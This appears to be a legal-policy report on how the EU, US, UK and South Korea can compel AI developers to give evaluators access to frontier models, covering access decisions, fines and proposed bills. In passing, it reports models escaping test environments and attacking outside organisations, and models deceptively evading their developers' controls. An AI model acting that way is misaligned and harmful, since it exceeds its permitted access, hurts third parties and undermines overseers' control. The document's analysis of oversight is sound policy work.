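Before using any of the first three powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It does not have to.

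The Commission can evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but the Commission must first find that the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. A provider could delay this kind of evaluation by continuing to send documents and arguing that the file is now complete. The second is to investigate systemic risks, which the Commission can do without first requesting information or suspecting the provider of breaking any rule. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation but is not required.

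The condition about insufficient information is a weak defence for the leading developers, because their models fall under the rules on systemic risk and the Commission can usually rely on the second ground instead. The Commission must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and give the company its reasons. These requirements are much easier to meet than the one for a competition raid, for which it needs serious indications of wrongdoing.

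Under Article 92, the Commission has to choose which model to test and justify its choice. The article does not require developers to submit each new model for testing before release, so a model the Commission does not choose is not tested under this power.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A developer that refuses access therefore withholds the evidence the Commission needs to make such a demand. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market without such a finding, as long as withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. It could therefore respond to a refusal with the harshest measure more easily than with a moderate one, an odd result that a court might not accept.

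### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", which left open whether the Commission could ask for a model's weights. The Commission answered this question in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), detailed rules that it adopted on 20 July and that took effect on 10 August.

When the Commission requests access by decision, the decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection. These standards matter because a developer could otherwise slow the tests while truthfully claiming to have given access throughout. For example, a set of tests that needs 500,000 queries would take almost 35 days if the developer limited the testers' account to ten a minute.

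Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the access may include:

- queries through an API, and internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a conversation with the model.

The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and its rules do not treat that as the upper limit. OpenAI voluntarily promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and then decided for itself what the phrase meant, whereas under the Regulation the Commission decides what access to require.

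EU law lets a regulator make a company run its product for outside testers, while American subpoena law leaves open whether a regulator can do so. The EU provider must supply working access within the deadline and ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

It is less clear whether the Commission can insist on a version of the model without safeguards. If the developer's employees already use such a version, the rule on employee access covers it. If none exists, the Commission could argue that the safeguards impede the evaluation, and the developer could reply that it only has to give access to the model it has, not build another one. The Commission's argument seems stronger if switching off a filter is enough, and the developer's seems stronger if it would have to retrain the model.

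The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record its access. A developer that can read the testers' queries learns what they are looking for, and it could train the next version to pass their tests. But developers use logs to notice when someone has stolen an account. An evaluator who can download weights without leaving a trace is a security risk, so a developer would have reason to object. The Regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the Commission might have to accept a compromise, such as logs that only a trusted third party can open.

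A developer that thinks a decision goes too far can ask for more time, if it gives reasons before the deadline. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Its best argument would probably be that the access is not "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", for example if the Commission demanded weights only to test how a chatbot answers medical questions. But a lawsuit does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension, and the court refused Nuctech one when the company objected to handing over e-mails stored in China.

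The developer may have a right to be heard before the Commission decides. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), model providers should have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, the EU's general law on checking products. That article gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against it, except in urgent cases. A developer would surely claim those ten days before giving access to an unreleased model.

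The Commission can send a developer written questions under Article 91, but Article 92 does not let it question the developer's staff. An engineer who knows that a safety test went wrong does not have to meet the testers.

### Who does the testing

The Act explicitly lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so a developer could not keep them out by disputing their legal status, as Stauffer did with the EPA's contractors.

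The Commission usually finds experts through a public call and can keep a standing list of them. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. Each expert must declare any interests, promise confidentiality and have adequate security.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier work for the Commission itself, and contracts with any model provider during at least the previous twelve months. Experience is hard to get without such contracts. Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, and the Commission would have to weigh those agreements even if it wanted the four organisations to test a Google model. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible, since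 a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

If a developer thinks an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, it can submit reasoned observations. The Commission may then end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the point. This is a very high standard, and a developer worried that an expert also works for a competitor could fail to meet it because it cannot see the expert's contracts. Nothing in the Regulation pauses the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

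### What happens if a developer refuses

A company can be fined just for failing to give access, whether deliberately or through negligence, and for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly. Article 101 sets the 3% limit for all of these failures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures match the Act's fines for misleading information about AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

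An AI developer that conceals a breach of its duties as a model provider risks the same maximum fine for the concealment as for the breach. This avoids a weakness of European competition law, under which a company can profit from destroying evidence because the fines for obstruction are lower than those for price-fixing. But withdrawing a model from the market may cost the developer much more than a fine, so it still has an incentive to hide a very bad result.

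The larger problem is speed, because the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. It does not have to let the company see the file until it has sent the findings. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can then read confidential documents on the company's behalf.

Suppose the Commission orders a developer on 1 March to give it access by 15 March to a model due for release in April, and the developer refuses. Even if the Commission sends its preliminary findings by 1 April, the developer has until 22 April to reply, and the Commission must then write a decision that can withstand a legal challenge. By then the model may have been on sale for weeks.

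The Commission probably cannot impose daily penalties on a model developer that refuses access, although they would put pressure on the developer from the first day. Article 101 authorises only fines. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, and the Implementing Regulation repeats the term in its rules on limitation periods. Neither text gives the Commission a power to impose such a payment or sets a maximum, and EU courts require a clear legal basis for any penalty. The mentions look like leftovers from drafting. Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 created daily penalties for AI systems, which makes it harder to argue that the power already existed for models.

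| | Fine for refusing access to a model | Daily penalty under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| For a company with a turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | About €2.7 million a day |
| When the company's liability starts to grow | After a separate procedure with at least 21 days for a reply | From the date set in the first decision |

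At the competition rate, the company in the table would have to refuse access for 219 days before it owed €600 million. The fine for refusing access is therefore the stronger deterrent in theory. But a company may doubt that the Commission would impose anything near the maximum, and the Commission's past fines for obstruction have usually been a small fraction of turnover.

The Commission can act faster in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, based only on a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. Since the Act obliges a provider to give access, refusing is itself an infringement. The Commission could argue that the release of an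 untested and possibly dangerous model makes the case urgent, and that the model should stay off the market until the provider lets the testers in.

A developer could make a serious argument that the Commission lacks the power to block a release through interim measures. The Implementing Regulation relies on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set out how evaluations work and which safeguards apply before a fine, and neither mentions blocking a release. The Commission cannot give itself a new power through implementing rules, so it would have to defend interim measures as a quick way of using Article 93, which lets it restrict sales. The Regulation is only a few months old, and no court has tested this power.

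A company cannot avoid a fine through delay alone. The Commission has five years to act, starting from the conduct or, if a refusal continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in the EU's courts.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office calls informal talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and planned to use its formal powers where such talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. On 1 August 2026, one day before those powers took effect, Reuters reported that the office was already holding such talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

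On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered. The AI Act has no such category for models, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. A provider that ignored a letter might still argue that the title misled it, but it would be taking a large risk for little benefit.

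The next requests concerned two incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

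Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model for compliance only when it has insufficient information, so the October requests may have been a step towards an access decision. The Commission had not made such a decision for either company by early December. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

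That statement concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission to publish access decisions, so it could have adopted one against another developer without announcing it. But it would be surprising if the Commission had begun with a company whose models had not broken into anyone's systems, so it has very probably never used its power to order access. The Regulation lets it use its investigative powers, including this one, before it opens formal proceedings.

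Christoph suggests looking at how the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect, but took almost two years to issue its first fine. At that pace, a fine in a case opened in December 2026 would come in late 2028.

A lack of staff may slow the AI Office further. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can save some effort by trusting companies that signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta did not and can expect more questions. But both companies under scrutiny for the summer's incidents are signatories,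 so whether a company signed is a poor guide to whether it needs an evaluation.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident found that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover such models even though their developers never release them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers doubt the Act reaches the incidents. The Commission's power to demand access depends on whether the Act covers these models, because Article 92 applies only to general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them.

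On a first reading, the Act favours the developers, because its definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A separate provision exempts research, testing and development activity before a release, and both incidents happened during testing.

The Commission could point to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, which treats a model as released once its developer builds it into a product that it sells. The same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are unaffected. Andrš points out that companies have described AI systems as heavily involved in their research and development. An internal model that helps to build the next commercial one might therefore well be essential.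 The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the break-ins had hit organisations in the EU, which could bear on whether people's rights were affected. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and a court could not use one to override the definition.

The Commission has a stronger claim to access when a model is being developed for release. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess systemic risks that arise from development. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its launch. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. A developer could still rely on the definition to contest access, and would have a strong incentive to do so if an evaluation threatened to delay the launch.

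The Commission could also avoid the dispute. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission could ask for records about the internal model when checking how the company manages risk for the models it sells. It would still lack a clear right to test the internal model, and Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise from models in internal use.

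### Borrowing powers from the rules on AI systems

Article 92 gives the Commission no express right to enter a developer's premises. "Access to the infrastructure" that hosts a model might include a visit to a data centre, but the Implementing Regulation does not let inspectors call the police if the developer refuses to let them in.

The Act does contain such powers for AI systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the law treats the model that writes its answers separately. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the AI Office's new powers over systems took effect on 2 August. Under the amended Article 75, the office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include systems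 used in policing, finance and critical infrastructure.

For these systems, the AI Office can do most of what competition inspectors do. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* shows that the member states intended this. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, seal rooms and question staff. If a company resists, the police can help, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires one. The office can also order a company to keep data it might otherwise delete. *Article 75c* adds daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

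| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems supervised by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Order access for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order a company to preserve data | No express power | Yes |
| Daily penalties | Probably not | Yes, for listed failures |

Refusing an inspection or ignoring a formal demand for information can lead to daily penalties. The list of such failures does not expressly include disobeying an order to give access to a system, which is the kind of access evaluators want most. Disobeying such an order might count as refusing to "submit to an investigation", but a penalty for it is less certain than for the listed failures.

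Market surveillance law lets authorities buy samples of a product under a cover identity, and the AI Office now has that power too. It works only after release, when testers could sign up to a chatbot as ordinary customers and check that it behaves the same way for them as it does on the account the developer gave to the Commission.

Article 74 goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Authorities can see the data sets used to develop these systems, and can demand source code if tests and documents have proved insufficient. National authorities that need information about the model inside such a system can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information, and the office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. But a general chatbot is not usually high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027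 at the earliest.

Information that the AI Office collects under Article 75a can be used for any purpose of the AI Act, including enforcing the rules on models. If inspectors examining ChatGPT at a European office came across evidence that the developer had hidden a dangerous test result for the underlying model, they could probably use it. But if the EU's courts apply the reasoning of the Deutsche Bahn case, inspectors could not plan the visit for that purpose. The Commission lost that case because it had told its inspectors in advance about a different complaint. The AI Office would need a genuine question about ChatGPT itself, such as whether it tells users that they are talking to a machine.

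The Commission's power to inspect ends at the EU's borders. The engineers who train the leading American models, and many of the computers that run them, are in the United States, where AI Office officials cannot enter a building or call on the police. If a model exists only there, the Commission has to rely on the developer's wish to sell in Europe.

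## Access to AI developers in the United States, Britain and South Korea

The leading AI developers are in the United States, so American officials can reach models that European inspectors cannot. But Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to let anyone test their models, so federal testing depends on agreements between the developers and the government.

### Promises to the White House

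CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has relied on voluntary agreements from the start. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release.

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. The president probably could not have made them compulsory by executive order alone, because such orders direct federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power.

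The companies made broader promises on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

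The commitment had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies (with xAI now represented by its owner, SpaceX) agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

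A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on 31 December that gave its auditor access to very little.

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies had raised this problem before the companies signed, in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition called the developers' voluntary transparency a step forward but said it would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

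### Does the White House approve releases?

The voluntary system may be stricter in practice than on paper. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, American developers already wait for permission before releasing such models.

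The events of September fit that description fairly well, since a request from the White House was enough to end the British testers' early access. But Hashim and colleagues name no law that makes approval compulsory, and the June order created voluntary reviews. A developer that released a model without waiting for approval would probably not break federal law.

The company would still be taking a risk, because the government is a large customer and can put pressure on it in other ways. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use emergency production powers against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the military use of its Claude models. Such pressure may be enough to make developers wait, but it creates no obligation that officials could enforce in court, and the next administration may not apply it.

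### What the states require

State laws on frontier AI are binding, but they mostly require developers to publish and report information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days, and send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

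New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Once it applies in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million. Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB 315.

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to let an official or an outside auditor test its models. Both states' laws count a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls as a reportable incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Because officials cannot examine the model themselves, the state relies on the deceived company to notice. If officials suspect that a company has lied, the attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena its records.

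California nearly went further with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year and show the attorney general the unredacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a consensus has since started to form around developers writing and publishing safety frameworks. This is much less burdensome for a developer than admitting an auditor, which probably helps explain the consensus.

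### What federal agencies could demand today

The FTC can order a company to file a special report even if it doesn't suspect wrongdoing, a power the salt producers challenged in 1950. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to report on their companion chatbots. Its questions included how the companies tested for harm to children. The FTC could also order a developer to report on other safety tests, but its job is to protect consumers and competition. To investigate a test for bioweapons risk, it would probably have to argue that the developer's safety claims had misled customers.

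The promises made at the White House could help the FTC here, because it has long treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. If a developer announced that it would hire an auditor and then did not, the FTC could sue. A settlement could require the company to accept regular outside assessments, as the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook did. It is unclear whether the FTC would want to do this. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

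The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president shape industrial production for national defence and, for that purpose, require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records, premises and property. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

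A president could issue a similar order again without waiting for Congress, and might even argue that a model is property that officials may inspect. But there are several weaknesses:

- The inspection has to serve the purposes of the Act, so it must have a connection with national defence.
- Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, and prosecutors may hesitate to seek prison for an executive who has a plausible legal objection.
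- Nothing in the inspection power clearly obliges a company to run a model for officials.
- Congress has to renew this part of the Act every few years, so the power lasts only as long as the latest renewal.

Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though they were writing about the chipmaker Nvidia. A committee could learn a lot from a developer's internal test results, but could not easily make the developer run new tests.

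### The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers

Most of the federal bills would fill this gap with a new duty. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has not become law.

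The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An official could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the access a developer owes depends on its size, measured over the previous three years:

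| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Examiner | An outside auditor, every year | The auditor, and also an independent verification organization (IVO) |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards adequate? |
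| Access owed | Materials, records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Security conditions | The company may ban copying and note-taking, and insist on review at its premises | The company may impose only reasonable conditions, narrowly tailored to protect its secrets |

An IVO is a private organisation licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but the developer chooses and hires it, as platforms do with their auditors in the EU. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the IVO to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. An IVO can also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough.

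The bill appears to let an IVO run new tests as well as check the developer's own, because it gives the IVO access to "systems" and records, and each IVO needs an approved plan that lists the benchmarks and methods it will use. A developer might still argue that the IVO can only check existing tests, since its task is to judge the company's framework and safeguards. The bill's wording is vaguer than that of the EU's rules, which name model weights and internal access, and a developer with good lawyers would probably exploit this.

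The bill is clearer than the EU's AI Act about internal models. The IVO's work covers risks from a developer's own use of a model as well as from its release, so a developer could not deny an IVO access to a model on the grounds that nobody outside the company uses it.

### If a developer refuses an IVO

If a very large developer won't let its IVO query a new model, the IVO cannot punish the developer, but it must describe the limitation in its report and may refer the matter to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of refusal and for an injunction ordering access. If the developer disobeyed the injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt, which would probably worry it much more than the penalty.

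A fixed penalty limit of $1 million a day is low for companies of this size. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, it is less than 2% of daily sales, while the European Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of daily sales in competition cases. The limit applies to each violation, however, so refusing several separate requests might multiply the total.

State attorneys general can bring the same lawsuit if they have opted in to the bill's reporting system, which would matter if the White House did not want a developer inspected. But once the federal Attorney General sues over the same violation, the state's case stops until the federal one ends, and it resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding it. A federal Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore hold up a state's case by suing and then delaying the federal case.

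The government would see less than the IVO. The bill's sections on audits and verification give officials no subpoena power and no right to enter a developer's premises, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions neither power. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident, and ask to see the IVO's unredacted report and supporting material. Failing to hand over that material is not among the violations that carry the daily penalty, so the government would have to rely on an injunction to get it.

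The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or its release or internal use, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, ten times the penalty for refusing access. A refusal would not be enough by itself for such a finding, so a developer that feared a very bad test result might save money by refusing the IVO access.

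If Congress had passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. Even if the first IVO with room for a client got its licence that day, developers would have another year to hire one. The first report could then arrive as late as February 2029, almost two years after the bill passed.

### State laws and the revised bill

Most criticism of the Obernolte–Trahan bills concerned their limits on state law. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework yet but thought the suspension would make it do more harm than good. The narrower July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reports. Trahan's office said it targeted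 the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Supporters saw this as a fair exchange. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backed the bill, pointed out that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. But it would have been a poor exchange for access, at least at first, because states would have lost the power to require their own audits long before the federal IVOs had written a report.

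Trahan later dropped this part. Her revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws alone and still relies on IVOs. It has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. She lost Obernolte's formal support because of the change, although the two are still talking.

### Licences and resident evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the assessments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier argued that Congress should require every developer to have truly independent monitors inside the company, since some developers were already asking for them.

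A licence makes refusal much less attractive, because a developer that kept assessors out would presumably get no approval, and the government would not have to sue. Licensing is weaker for models used internally, because a company can get a good deal of value from a powerful model without releasing it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception." The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release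 that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, a precedent for resident inspectors at AI developers. A resident inspector learns which team ran which test and notices when a team suddenly stops running them, whereas one who visits twice a year has to ask. But nuclear operators hold licences and have been closely supervised for decades, so AI developers would have better grounds to object that a resident inspector amounts to a constant search without a warrant.

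Hashim and colleagues see timing as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

S. 2938, an older bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require the most access. It has not become law. Its stated purpose was to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers would have to hand over whatever a federal testing programme requested, including code, training data and weights. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*), whereas the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum. A drawback of the bill is that the government would hold copies of several companies' weights, which would be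 a very attractive target for thieves.

| Bill | Status | Who examines the developer | What refusing access would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised by Trahan | Auditors and licensed IVOs | Up to $1 million a day in the July text, if a court orders it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Licensed IVOs | Presumably no approval, so no release |
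| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The sponsors promise civil penalties for violations |
| S. 2938 | Introduced in 2025 | A federal testing programme | No release, and at least $1 million a day |

Other drafts have circulated. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

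Any of these bills would be far from becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed their commitment in September, and he can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

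### Government testers or licensed companies

Supporters of IVOs argue that the government could not test AI models well because nobody yet knows how to do it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the necessary tests do not exist and that experts cannot say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. The science therefore has to develop quickly, and the author thinks private verifiers are more likely to achieve this than a federal agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" for similar reasons, which he gives in an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act archived by Capitol Releases.

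The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a federal proposal that relied on private assessors. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that if developers need CAISI's clearance, CAISI's staffing will limit how strong the requirement is.

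For access, the second argument seems better. Competition improves a product when customers want a good one, but a developer that hires its own verifier may want a quick and friendly review. Five developers could support only a handful of verifiers, and losing one client would hurt any of them badly. The Examiner's point about immature science is true, but a government agency can hire outside specialists for particular tests and keep the legal power to itself, as the European Commission does.

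Government testers also have a weakness, because the administration they answer to can tell them to stay away, as the British learned indirectly in September. A law could give government testers the power of access and let state attorneys general enforce it.

### Britain's two regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute still depends on developers to grant it access voluntarily. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed a law that compels them to give access to those models. It has, however, given Ofcom many of the powers such a law would need.

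Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require an online service to provide information, including information it has to produce specially. It can also require the company to perform a test or demonstration, and to let Ofcom officials watch remotely, in real time, how features and algorithms work.

If Ofcom wanted to know whether a platform's recommendation system pushes self-harm videos to teenagers, it could order the platform to set up test accounts with a 14-year-old's profile, run a set series of searches on them, and let Ofcom's staff watch what the system recommends. The platform's duty to do this work is the one an AI evaluator most needs developers to have, and American subpoena law leaves it in doubt.

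Ofcom can also enter business premises in Britain, normally after giving at least seven days' notice, and can get a warrant from a magistrate if the company refuses entry. It can fine companies that ignore its demands for information, though 4chan's refusal to pay has shown that such fines are hard to enforce abroad.

Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers search engines, pornography sites and services on which people share content. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot has features of this kind, such as web search. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could act because X is a social network. The Act would have been of little help if Ofcom had wanted to examine Grok's next version before release, because an unreleased model has no users.

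Parliament has therefore already accepted that a regulator may make a technology company run tests and show the results. Extending that power to AI developers would be a smaller legal step than it looks. Enforcing a British order against a company in the United States would be the harder problem, as it is with Ofcom's fines.

### South Korea's inspections

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is one of the few general AI laws that let officials enter a developer's office. The Act requires companies to tell users about certain uses of AI and sets extra duties for systems in sensitive fields such as medicine. Developers of systems above the government's computing threshold of 10^26 operations must also identify and reduce risks and report to the science ministry on how they have done so.

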